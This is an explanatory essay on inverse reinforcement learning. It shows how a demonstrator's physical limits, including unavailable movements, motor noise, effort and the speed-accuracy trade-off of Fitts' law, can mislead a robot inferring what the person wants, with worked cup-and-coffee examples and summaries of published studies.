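# Separating what a demonstrator wants from what their body lets them do

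## How a goal is read from a movement

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from a record of what they did. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to show than to write down, which is true of much of what they want robots to do with their hands. But the recorded movements depend on the person's body as well as their goal.

Suppose a person moves a cup 300 mm across a table to a tray. The hand speeds up, slows over the last stretch, and sets the cup down 8 mm to the left of the tray's centre. Presumably the person wanted the cup on the tray, but the slow finish is harder to interpret. The cup may have been full and the person careful not to spill it, or the person may have been in a hurry and slowed only because a fast hand tends to miss. The 8 mm offset could be deliberate, to leave room for a spoon on the right, or it could be random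 scatter. If it were scatter, the next ten cups would land all around the centre, but a recording of one cup looks the same either way.

### Running a plan backwards

The recording is a demonstration, and the person who gives it is the demonstrator. From it, the machine has to infer a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the demonstrator wants them. A reward function for the cup might take off one point for each millimetre from the centre of the tray and a hundred points for a spill. (A cost is a negative reward.) Ordinary planning looks for the behaviour that scores best under a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to use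 it to model how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward under which it would act well.

Control engineers and movement scientists make the same inference under the name inverse optimal control. They usually start with a list of candidate cost terms and estimate how heavily each is weighted. *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives* (Westermann, Lin and Kulić, 2020) includes both task objectives and objectives internal to the person, such as keeping effort low. Some writers treat inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as synonyms. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. Inverse optimal control assumes that the movement was the best possible by some criterion, whereas IRL gives every movement a probability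 and looks for the cost function that makes the observed ones likely. The difference in purpose probably matters more, because a movement scientist wants to know how heavily a person weighs effort, while an engineer who wants a robot to put cups on trays needs to separate that weighting from the goal.

Inferring a goal from a movement requires an assumption about how people's goals produce their movements. This assumption is called the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call it a behavioural model and define it as a function that takes a reward and returns the behaviour of someone who has that reward. The simplest human model assumes perfect optimality, which doesn't suit real people because a single slip of the hand would permanently rule out the true reward. The usual replacement allows slips but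 assumes that those that lose a lot of reward are rare.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

That replacement is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. For demonstrations, Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a form that comes to this:

P(movement) = exp(β × reward of the movement) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all movements in the choice set

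P(movement) is the probability that a person with a given reward function makes exactly this movement. The reward is the score of the whole movement. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by the same factor.

β (beta) is the rationality coefficient, and it fixes how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, all movements are equally likely. If two movements are one point apart, a β of 1 gives the better one a probability of 73 per cent, and a β of 5 more than 99 per cent. The number means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards: double every reward, halve β, and all the probabilities stay where they were.

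The choice set holds all the demonstrations that this person could have given. Dividing by the sum over the set makes the probabilities add up to one, and makes each movement's probability depend on the other movements in the set. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) illustrates this with two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, each with a probability of one half. If the set gains two more paths on the right, much like the one already there, each of the four has a probability of one quarter, so the left path's probability halves even though the path itself hasn't changed.

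The learner infers the goal from a movement using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the initial plausibility of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed movement under that reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In a simplified version of the cup example, the cup can land dead centre or 8 mm to the left, and two candidate rewards start out equally plausible. The "centre" reward gives 1 for dead centre and 0 for the left spot, while the "anywhere" reward gives 1 for both. The cup lands on the left. With β at 2, the probability of that landing is 0.12 under "centre" and 0.5 under "anywhere", so the plausibility of "centre" drops from 50 per cent to 19 per cent. With β at 0.5, it drops only to 43 per cent.

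A slip of the hand therefore counts as evidence that the person does not care where the cup goes, and the strength of that evidence depends on a number, β. Most current Bayesian IRL methods require their designers to specify β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and a wrong value can bias what the method learns.

Bobu and colleagues trace the formula to the psychologists Luce and Shepard and to choices among separate options. Rawat and Rust explain how economists reach the same formula by assuming that the person chooses perfectly, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random. An early Bayesian version of IRL instead treats the randomness as error in optimising. An unsteady hand fits neither account, because the person made the right choice for the right reasons but their arm moved slightly differently from how they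 intended.

### Four places where a body enters

A demonstrator's body bears on this inference in four places: which movements are in the choice set, what follows from each action, how much random error is added, and what the movement costs the person. A model of human movement used by Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, has separate terms for three of them. In words, it reads:

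next state = A × state + B × command + background noise + noise that grows with the command

cost = Q × (state)² + R × (command)², summed over the movement

The state is where the hand and cup are and how fast they are going; the command is what the nervous system sends to the muscles. A and B make up the dynamics, the rule that says which state follows when an action is taken in a given state. Q carries the task, here the distance still to go to the tray. R is the price of exertion. (The letters stand for matrices in the original, and the model also includes noisy senses.)

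Dynamics matter to the inference because people choose actions for their consequences. The person with the cup might brake early because a moving arm takes time to stop. If the learner's model assumes the arm can stop instantly, the learner could mistake the early braking for a preference for gentle arrivals.

Noise makes the cup miss its mark, and it can also change the movement a person chooses. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) models both effects. It separates the action a person intends from the response they produce, which is scattered around the intention, and it assumes the person takes this scatter into account when choosing what to intend. Someone who knows that stronger commands make their hand movements more variable has a reason to use weaker ones where precision matters. The 8 mm miss and the slow finish may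 therefore have the same cause.

Exertion is hard to classify because it is a fact about the body and also something the person minds. The reward behind a movement therefore has two parts: a task reward, which concerns what happens in the world, and an effort cost, which concerns the exertion or discomfort of moving. A person who slides the cup along the table instead of lifting it may be doing so only to save effort. *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers in movement science commonly assume that rewards change from task to task while a person's sense of effort stays the same. If that held, a person's effort cost could be measured once and subtracted in every task.

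The equations above leave out the choice set, meaning the movements a person is able to make. They penalize large commands and make them noisy, but they rule none out. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) includes such limits in its model of a reaching arm, which keeps each joint angle between a lower and an upper bound and caps each joint's speed. Movements outside those bounds are unavailable to the person, rather than options the person considered and rejected.

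Schultheis and colleagues take everything in their model as given except Q and R. They argue that researchers in their field often have quite accurate models of the dynamics and the noise, while the costs are usually what they understand least. In a laboratory, with known equipment and a well-studied task, that is a fair bargain. A household robot watching a stranger has no such measurements, and a standard learner fills all four places with whatever is convenient:

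- **Choice set:** every trajectory. Jeon and colleagues use this set for demonstrations, and warn that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it. A robot may credit the person with abilities the person lacks, as Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out.
- **Dynamics:** known in advance. Classic maximum-entropy IRL, a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational model, needs the rule from action to next state before it can start, as Rawat and Rust note. The learner typically assumes that the demonstrator plans with this same rule.
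- **Noise:** one β for everything. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of human feedback.
- **Effort:** none. The reward often covers only features of the world, such as where the cup ends up. Some of the methods in Rawat and Rust's survey restrict it to states and exclude actions, which leaves exertion no place to appear.

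The default noise model can misrepresent errors in movement. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an error depends on how much reward it loses, so serious errors are rare and trivial ones common. In the model of Schultheis and colleagues, the noise depends on the size of the motor command, so the stakes affect it only if they change how the person moves. No single value of β makes the Boltzmann model reproduce this pattern.

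With all four defaults fixed, the reward is the only part of the human model that can still change. The fitting procedure will therefore adjust the reward to compensate, as far as it can, for anything the defaults get wrong about the arm.

### Copying a movement and inferring a preference

A machine can also learn from the cup demonstration without modelling what the person wants. Behavioural cloning trains it to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, compares this approach with IRL on the task of driving across a city as quickly as possible. A machine trained by cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited. IRL can identify what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the machine can then plan its own routes.

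Another reason the textbook gives for inferring rewards is that the best policy for the expert may not be the best for a machine with different dynamics, shape or capabilities. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, explains that copying may even be impossible. Where a robot's torque limits or friction differ from the dynamics of human muscle, the robot may have no action that takes it to the state the person reached next. Engineers hope to carry the reward over from one body to the other instead. IRL is therefore most attractive when the two bodies differ, which is also when a mistake about the demonstrator's body does the most damage.

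Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes for inferring preferences. If the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the person's real ones, so long as they help the machine imitate. If the aim is to find out what someone wants, the inferred preferences must be correct. A robot that copies the cup movement will slow down at the end and land 8 mm to the left. On the same tray, with an arm much like the person's, that is about as good as what the person did.

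An inferred reward can be used on a different body, and any error in it carries over. Suppose a learner infers from its one recording a reward for landing the cup 8 mm left of centre, and that reward is then used on a robot arm accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. The person would have hit the centre now and then, but the robot will miss it every time, including on a tray so narrow that 8 mm puts the cup over the edge. The opposite error can also cause harm. If the cup held hot tea and the person slowed down at the end on purpose, a learner that attributes the slowness to a weak arm will leave it out of the reward, and a robot without that weakness will spill the tea.

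More recordings would soon expose the mistake about the 8 mm, because the landings would scatter. They wouldn't explain the slow finish, because the same person at the same table will slow down every time, whatever the reason. Rawat and Rust describe the general difficulty that different rewards can explain behaviour equally well in the setting where it was observed, but lead to different behaviour once the rule for how actions determine the next state changes. Replacing the person's arm with a stronger and faster one changes that rule.

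## Movements a person is unable to make

The simplest physical limit is a movement that the person cannot make at all. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. Keeping the cup level requires coordinating many joints with a simple joystick. An expert can do this, but a beginner may spill most of the coffee and manage only to keep the cup from turning upside down. A learner that assumes the beginner could have kept the cup level will treat the tilt as a choice and infer preferences that explain it.

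### "Could not" and "chose not to"

A person's choice set is all the movements they could have made on that occasion, with their body and the controls they had. The same person therefore has a much more limited choice set when steering the arm than when carrying the cup by hand.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, a movement outside the choice set has zero probability whatever the person wants, so its absence from the recording cannot favour one reward function over another. If the movement was in the set, its absence is evidence against every reward function that scores it highly. To interpret the demonstration, the learner therefore needs to know which movements were available, but the recording shows only the one the person chose.

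Failing to notice an option affects the inference about what a person wants in the same way as being physically unable to take it. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing a cheaper one. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

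The model also can't represent a movement that a person manages only some of the time. A beginner might keep the cup level once in fifty attempts, but a choice set can only include that movement or leave it out.

### The coffee calculation

Suppose the joystick user can spill either 75 per cent of the coffee or all of it, with no other options, and spills 75 per cent. The learner initially considers two reward functions equally plausible. "Spill little" gives a reward of minus the fraction spilled, which is −0.75 here, and "spill much" gives plus that fraction. The rationality coefficient β is 5.

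With the true choice set, the learner compares two options. Under "spill little", exp(5 × −0.75) is 0.0235 and exp(5 × −1) is 0.0067, so the probability of the 75 per cent spill is 0.0235 ÷ (0.0235 + 0.0067), or 0.78. Under "spill much", it is 0.22. Since the two rewards were equally plausible at the start, the plausibility of "spill little" is now 78 per cent.

Now suppose the learner assumes that the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Under "spill little", the three cleaner options have nearly all the probability, and what the person did has a probability of 0.017. Under "spill much", its probability is 0.205. The plausibility of "spill little" therefore drops to 8 per cent. Only the list of alternatives has changed between the two calculations, while the demonstration, the rewards and β are the same.

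More data makes the error worse. After three cups, each with 75 per cent spilled, the learner with the true choice set gives "spill little" a probability of 98 per cent, while the learner with the longer list gives it less than 0.1 per cent. Raising β also increases the error. At a β of 10, a single cup pushes "spill little" below 1 per cent.

Because the options on each list are evenly spaced, whether the observed spill looks careful or deliberate depends only on whether it is below or above the middle of the list. A 75 per cent spill looks careful on the true list, where the middle is 87.5 per cent, but deliberate on the longer list, where the middle is 50 per cent.

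### Which errors do the damage

The choice set a learner assumes can leave out movements the person could have made, include movements they could not make, or both. Freedman and colleagues classified the possible errors this way, and also by whether the person could make the best movement in either set. They set aside cases where the person makes a movement missing from the learner's set, because the learner would detect this and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

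They measured each kind of error in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava, a goal in one corner and a fixed penalty for every step. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their choice set. The learner then inferred the reward twice, once with the person's true set and once with a wrong one. Regret, in the table below, is the true reward lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first, so a negative figure means the learner did better with the wrong set. Each figure is an average over 24 trials.

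| Could the person make the best movement on either list? | The learner's list, compared with the true one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some movements missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some movements added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Some movements added | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the two figures, 0.04 and −0.04, must be equal and opposite if the person would give the same demonstration from a short list and from a long one. In that case, the learner's loss when the person has the long list and the learner assumes the short one equals its gain when the lists are swapped. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero, though the learner can still be wrong about a particular person.

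The 2.059 comes from rare, large losses. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, but in the worst trial of this kind the learner lost 24.7. Such losses occur when the person's demonstration is the worst movement on the learner's list. In one example, the person has only two paths, both long and both through lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list omits the path the person rejected and adds several that are shorter and have less lava. The demonstration then has the most lava and the most steps of any path on the list, so the learner infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person actually dislikes both.

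This complete reversal requires both kinds of mistake. If the person could make the best movement, they made it, so nothing on the learner's list is better. If the list omits nothing, it still contains the options that the person rejected as worse. In the lava example, the list had additions but no omissions, and the learner correctly inferred that the person dislikes lava but wrongly inferred that they like long paths.

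The learner's five-option coffee list also has additions and no omissions, and with only two rewards to choose between, that was enough to make the learner infer the opposite of what the person wanted. If the learner also dropped the 100 per cent spill from its list, the 75 per cent spill would be the worst option left, and the probability of "spill little" would fall from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. A small addition can do a lot of harm. In another of the grid experiments, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner's list had one extra path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and the resulting regret was 0.666.

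If the list of possible movements is too long, nothing the person does can contradict it, so there is no obvious warning. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a subtler check. Their learner estimates β along with the reward. If no reward explains the person's behaviour well, β comes out low and the learner gives its conclusions less weight. They designed the check for wishes that the robot has no way to represent, and they warn that a wrong hypothesis may still fit tolerably well. In the coffee example, the best fit on the five-option list is "spill much" with a β of about 2, which gives the 75 per cent spill a probability of 26 per cent, against 20 per cent for choosing at random. One cup therefore barely favours "spill much" over random choice, but ten identical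 cups favour it by about fourteen to one.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, since that makes the disastrous combination less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite. Much of the disagreement seems to be about who is demonstrating. When people can make the best movement, extra entries on the list do no harm on average. People with physical limits often cannot make it, and the shorter list works better for them. A list that only leaves movements out contains none that the person is unable to make, and its mean regret in the table is 0.04, compared with 0.228 for a list with impossible movements added. This advantage holds only if the person could have made every movement on the list.

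### Assuming that people can do less

Jonnavittula and Losey support their advice with four propositions. The first three assume the person always makes the best movement available, and they use an ideal learner, which knows the true choice set, as the standard of comparison.

1. A learner that overestimates the person's abilities becomes more confident than the ideal learner. One that underestimates them stays less confident.
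2. At worst, overestimating leads the learner to be certain of the wrong reward.
3. At worst, underestimating teaches the learner nothing.
4. Waiting for people to reveal their own choice sets takes too long.

A learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly rational keeps a reward function only if the demonstration is the best movement for that reward on the learner's list of possible movements. Adding a movement to the list can rule out more rewards, and if the person could not make that movement, it may rule out the true one. If the list contains only the demonstration, no reward is ruled out and the learner's beliefs do not change.

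The fourth proposition drops the assumption of perfect rationality and gives an upper limit on the chance that a person trying to teach a task will ever show their worst option. With two options (tilting the cup and turning it over), a β of 5 and 50 demonstrations, the chance that the person turns the cup over even once is at most 29 per cent.

Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the learner generate the rest of the list from the demonstrations, in three ways.

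- **Noisy deformations:** the learner bends the recorded path at random, as if the person had nudged the stick the wrong way.
- **Sparse inputs:** it searches for a path close to the recorded one that needs fewer or smaller commands, as if the person had paid less attention.
- **Consistent inputs:** it searches for a nearby path on which the commands change as little as possible from one moment to the next, as if the person had held the stick still.

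For the last two, the learner generates alternatives by minimising the distance from the demonstration plus a penalty on the commands or on changes in the commands. The designer sets the size of the penalty. Someone struggling to keep a cup level makes many small adjustments. The alternatives lack these adjustments, so the cup tips further and spills more than it did in the demonstration, and the learner infers that the person was trying not to spill.

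The tests used simulated people who had a handicap in each of four tasks. In one, the person steered a point around lava that they could see only from close by, which limited their sight more than their movement. In two others, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the person could change commands only every so often, as if they reacted slowly. In the fourth, the person had to guide three race cars through obstacles while controlling only one at a time. The method assigned a higher probability to the true reward than standard Bayesian IRL, which assumed that the person could do anything and became overconfident.

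Ten students then steered a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker precisely, and carry coffee upright. The researchers made each task impossible to do well. For the bin, the students could control the gripper's position but not its rotation. For the marker, the researchers added random noise to the arm's motion. For the coffee, they linked sideways movement to rotation, so that crossing the table tilted the cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each task. Standard Bayesian IRL learned to repeat the flawed demonstrations. A learner that used only noisy deformations did better. The full method came closest to the intended reward, and the students rated it highest.

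This is fair evidence that the method can infer what people want despite limits on their movement, but the sample was small, and healthy students using an altered joystick only roughly represent people with disabilities, whose limits are not programmed. Jonnavittula and Losey say that the three procedures need tuning, perhaps separately for each environment. In every task, the participants also wanted something better than they could show, so the study did not test how a learner built on that assumption performs when it is false.

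Later work from the same laboratory drops the reward but keeps the idea that people intend more than they demonstrate. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) surrounds each recorded action with a set of nearby actions that the teacher may have intended, and looks for a simple policy that stays within those sets. The method worked better than copying the recorded actions when tested on demonstrations from 20 people, including some who played air hockey through a robot arm and sometimes missed the puck. Somebody has to judge the teacher's ability beforehand, because designers set the radius of the sets, small for experts and large for novices. The method also assumes that all the teachers intend the same task. It suits errors that vary between attempts. If everyone misses in the same direction because the controls pull that way, the simplest policy will probably do so too.

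### Someone who meant to pour

A different joystick user wants to empty the cup into a sink. The controls let this person spill 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent but cannot tip the cup any further, so the person spills 75 per cent. With the true choice set, "spill much" has a plausibility of 98 per cent.

A learner that treats every demonstration as someone's best attempt at something better will compare the 75 per cent spill with something worse, such as a cup turned right over. Its list is then 75 and 100 per cent, which was correct for the clumsy carrier, and it gives "spill little" 78 per cent. The third proposition does not apply here, because it covers only lists that lie wholly within the person's abilities, and the pourer could not make the 100 per cent spill. The list also omits the smaller spills that the pourer rejected. Including an impossible movement while omitting rejected ones was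 the disastrous combination in the grid experiments.

The procedures of Jonnavittula and Losey would not always make this mistake. They work from the person's commands, so if tipping the cup takes a deliberate twist of the stick, the sparser version of the demonstration leaves out the twist and spills less. The learner would then correctly infer that the person wanted to pour. The mistake is more likely when a person wants to pour out three quarters of the cup and then stop. Stopping takes a command, and the simpler versions that leave it out empty the cup. Because these versions spill more than the person did, a learner choosing between the two rewards will infer that the person was trying not to spill.

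A cautious learner could allow for either list being right by giving the carrier's list and the pourer's list equal weight and averaging the probabilities. After seeing the 75 per cent spill, it would give "spill little" a probability of 46 per cent, almost the same as at the start.

### Lists made from earlier choices

Economists have the same problem with shoppers, because purchase records don't show which options each shopper was choosing from. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that wrongly adding options to a shopper's list biases the estimated preferences, even with unlimited data. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) found that more than three in four households must have had limited choice sets for their choices of car insurance deductible to make sense.

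One remedy, which the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1977, is to average over all the lists of options the person might have had, as the cautious learner did with two. The number of lists doubles with every option, so 20 possible movements give more than a million lists. Averaging also requires a model of how people come to have their lists, which for a demonstrator would be a model of physical ability.

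The other remedy derives from work by Daniel McFadden in 1978 and does not require a full list of what the person could have done. In the Boltzmann-rational model, which economists call the logit model, the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. Over many cups, the clumsy carrier will spill 75 per cent of the coffee about 3.5 times as often as 100 per cent, while the pourer will spill 75 per cent about 3.5 times as often as 50 per cent. A learner that compares only the results it has seen can therefore infer that the carrier prefers smaller spills and the pourer prefers larger ones. The method depends on the variation coming from choice, as the model assumes. If it comes from random motor error, the frequencies reflect the person's motor control rather than their preferences.

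The shorter list must also have a kind of symmetry among its members, a requirement that Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) added to correct their own survey in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*. In the standard version, which Guevara (2026) gives in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, the procedure must have been equally likely to produce the same list whichever option on it the person had chosen. Otherwise the estimate needs a correction. The lists generated by Jonnavittula and Losey do not meet this condition, because the learner makes them by degrading the movement that the person showed, so a different demonstration would have produced a different list. Much of the method's conclusion therefore comes from the assumption that the alternatives are worse, which is true for the carrier but not for the pourer.

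Guevara proves that a person's own earlier choices can serve as the choice set if the options and their probabilities stay the same each time and the number of earlier choices grows large. In simulations, five earlier choices were often enough. The estimates failed when the features of the options changed between occasions. When a person is learning to use a joystick, the options change within an afternoon, because practice adds movements to the choice set and tiredness removes them.

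*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that economists have usually separated preferences from unseen choice sets by restricting one or the other, or by relying on particular kinds of variation in the data. A robot's designer has to do something similar. For a demonstrator with physical limits, the most natural way to restrict the choice set would be to measure what that person can do.

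### Pushing a robot arm

People can also teach a robot by taking hold of its arm and pushing it onto a better path. They choose from the pushes they can make, which rarely include the exact one they want. Someone who wants the arm to carry a cup lower may be unable to do so without tilting the cup, because the arm has seven joints and they are holding it in only one place. If the learner's model assumes they could have kept the cup level while lowering it, it will infer that they wanted the tilt too.

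Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compared two ways of learning from such pushes. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the cup above the table and its angle. The learner bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person intended. It then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the intended path − feature total on the planned path)

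α sets the step size. "All-at-once" learning applies the rule to every feature, while "one-at-a-time" learning applies it only to the feature that changed most and treats the other changes as side effects.

In simulation, all-at-once and one-at-a-time learning performed identically when the person's corrections were perfect. The researchers then simulated a person who tended to accidentally pull the robot's arm towards their body while lowering the cup. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning, because all-at-once learning treated the accidental pull as intentional and the person had to undo it.

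Twelve people then corrected a real seven-joint arm. When the robot started with both the height and the angle of the cup wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended closer to the intended reward than all-at-once learning did. When only the height was wrong, one-at-a-time learning protected the already correct angle but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, though it did not reduce the time or force that people spent on corrections. The rule is rough because the feature that changes most may be the one that the arm makes easiest to change, and because a person who wants two changes at once has to make them in separate pushes.

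Another way to remove the side effects is to have people move the objects instead of the arm. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's motion unchanged in a virtual scene while the person moves the objects. If the person drags a laptop out from under the arm, only the laptop can explain the edit, because the arm's motion stays the same. In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models could tell which object to avoid when they learned from movements of the arm. Given movements of the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right rule, two others avoided too wide an area, and an older method failed. The researchers made all these edits themselves and have not yet tested the approach with users. People also cannot use it to ask for a change in the motion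 itself, such as a slower approach.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, still use physical corrections but draw a weaker conclusion from them. The learner assumes only that the person preferred the corrected path to the one the robot was about to follow, not that it was the best path they could imagine. Both paths are recorded, so the learner doesn't have to guess what else the person could have done. On 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons were particularly good at identifying the person's goal.

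The same interpretation works for both coffee drinkers. If the robot was about to empty the cup and the person's correction reduced the spill to 75 per cent, the person wanted less spilled. If it was about to spill nothing and the correction raised the spill to 75 per cent, the person wanted to pour. But this works only if the robot already has a plan for the person to correct, and it doesn't tell us how much further either person would have gone with better control of the arm.

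## Speed, precision and Fitts' law

Some physical limits rule out combinations instead of single movements. A person carrying a cup can move fast, and can set the cup down within a few millimetres of a mark, but cannot do both at once. Fitts' law describes this trade-off. It predicts how long a person in a hurry takes to reach a target:

movement time = a + b × log2(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width along the direction of movement, so someone aiming at the centre can stop up to half of W too early or too late and still hit the target. The logarithm is the movement's difficulty in bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds at most one bit, and each bit adds b seconds. The constant a is the part of the time that does not depend on difficulty.

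### Tapping plates and moving pins

The law comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts. In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System* (1954), he had sixteen men tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus for 15 seconds at a time. The plates were a quarter of an inch to two inches wide and 2 to 16 inches apart. Fitts told the men to put accuracy before speed, and they missed only 1.2 per cent of taps.

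A tap took 0.18 seconds in the easiest arrangement and 0.73 in the hardest. The time depended mainly on the ratio of distance to width. In the four arrangements where the distance was eight times the width, taps took 0.39, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.39 seconds on plates a quarter, a half, one and two inches wide. Fitts measured difficulty as log2(2D/W), where D is the distance and W the width, and a straight line fitted to the sixteen average times rises by about 0.095 seconds per bit. Scott MacKenzie later proposed log2(D/W + 1), which is now more common.

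When the men used a stylus sixteen times as heavy, no average time rose by more than 12 per cent. They always used the heavy one on the second day, so practice may have hidden some of its effect. Fitts concluded that the control a movement needs limits speed more than the physical work does. In two further experiments, people moved washers from pin to pin and pins from hole to hole, with no misses allowed, and movement times increased with the difficulty of the task in much the same way.

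Later researchers found the same pattern in movements of the feet and lower lip, in aiming with the head, under water, and in old people, young people and people who had taken drugs. *Evaluation of speed-accuracy trade-off in a computer task* applies Fitts' test to people with cerebral palsy. The values of a and b change with the person, the limb and the device, so together they can summarise how quickly one person can be precise with one set of controls. A learner without these values has to guess how quickly that person can be precise.

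### Mistaking precision for a liking for slowness

Suppose a hurried person, whose Fitts' law constants are a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds per bit, moves cups 300 mm onto two trays. The wide tray allows 100 mm of leeway, so the difficulty is 2 bits and each move takes 0.4 seconds. The narrow tray allows 20 mm, so the difficulty is 4 bits and each move takes 0.7 seconds.

A learner that treats speed as freely chosen assumes that the person could have reached the narrow tray in 0.4 seconds too. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for two reward functions. "Hurry" takes off a point for each tenth of a second, and "linger" adds a point for each tenth of a second spent on the way to the narrow tray. With a rationality coefficient β of 1, the slower movement has a 5 per cent probability under "hurry" and a 95 per cent probability under "linger". After a single cup, the learner puts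 the probability that the person likes to linger at 95 per cent.

The arithmetic is the same if the second reward function penalizes fast movement near the narrow tray. Such a learner would infer a danger, or an attraction, around every keyhole and plug socket. A robot with a very accurate arm would then slow down near each one without needing to.

Unlike the joystick user who couldn't keep a coffee cup level, this person could have made the 0.4-second movement, but would often have missed the tray. A learner can therefore keep fast movements in the choice set and still avoid the mistake, as long as its body model includes the misses that come with them.

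### A simulated arm with no reason to dawdle

Researchers can't be certain what reward lies behind the slowing in people, but they can choose the reward in a simulation. In *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2021) trained a model of the human shoulder, arm and hand to touch targets with its index finger. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The skeleton is realistic and has seven joint movements, but each is driven by a simplified actuator with muscle-like delays instead of individual muscles.

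The arm lost one point for every hundredth of a second until it reached the target. The reward included nothing for saving effort, moving smoothly or taking care, though the training algorithm added a bonus for varied actions to help the arm explore. Two kinds of random error disturbed the commands, which ranged from −1 to 1. One had a standard deviation of 10.3 per cent of the command's size, and the other had a constant standard deviation of 0.185.

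The trained arm then succeeded at all 6,500 test movements, which ranged in difficulty from 1 to 4 bits. Its median times rose almost perfectly linearly with difficulty, as Fitts' law predicts, although Fitts tested a wider range. The arm slowed down for small targets because fast movements need strong commands, which are less accurate. Its reward penalised every moment of delay, so a learner that inferred a preference for slowness would have inferred the opposite of what the arm was rewarded for.

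The experiment shows that haste and noise are enough to produce the law, but not that people want only to be quick. The model also had perfect information about its own joints and the target, which people lack, and Fischer and colleagues set the model's strength from recordings of one person.

The same arm slowed down on curves, as people do when they draw or write. According to the two-thirds power law, the speed of the hand is roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of the curve. The "two-thirds" comes from an equivalent formula for the rate of turning. Fischer and colleagues had the arm trace an ellipse 150 mm wide and 60 mm high as fast as it could for a minute. Under the law, a hand tracing a perfect ellipse of that size would move 2.5 times as fast along the flat sides as around the tight ends. In the simulation, speed grew with the radius to the power of 0.35, close to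 one third. The fit explained 71 per cent of the variation, less than for Fitts' law, and the arm flattened one part of the ellipse.

Curves can mislead a learner in the same way as small targets. A person who carries a cup around a bottle may have to turn most sharply next to it, and so will move slowest there. A learner that ignores the power law could mistake this slowness for fear of knocking the bottle over.

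### What the speed reveals

Speed is still evidence about what the person wants, because it depends on how precise they were trying to be. A learner that knows a and b can run Fitts' law backwards:

W = D ÷ (2^((movement time − a) ÷ b) − 1)

W is now the tolerance the person aimed for, which may be smaller than the tray. Suppose the cup travels 300 mm in 0.7 seconds and a is 0.1 seconds, which leaves 0.6 seconds for precision. If b is 0.15 seconds per bit, that is enough for 4 bits. D/W + 1 is then 16, so W is 300 ÷ 15, or 20 mm. If b is 0.30 seconds per bit, 0.6 seconds is enough for only 2 bits. D/W + 1 is then 4, so W is 300 ÷ 3, or 100 mm.

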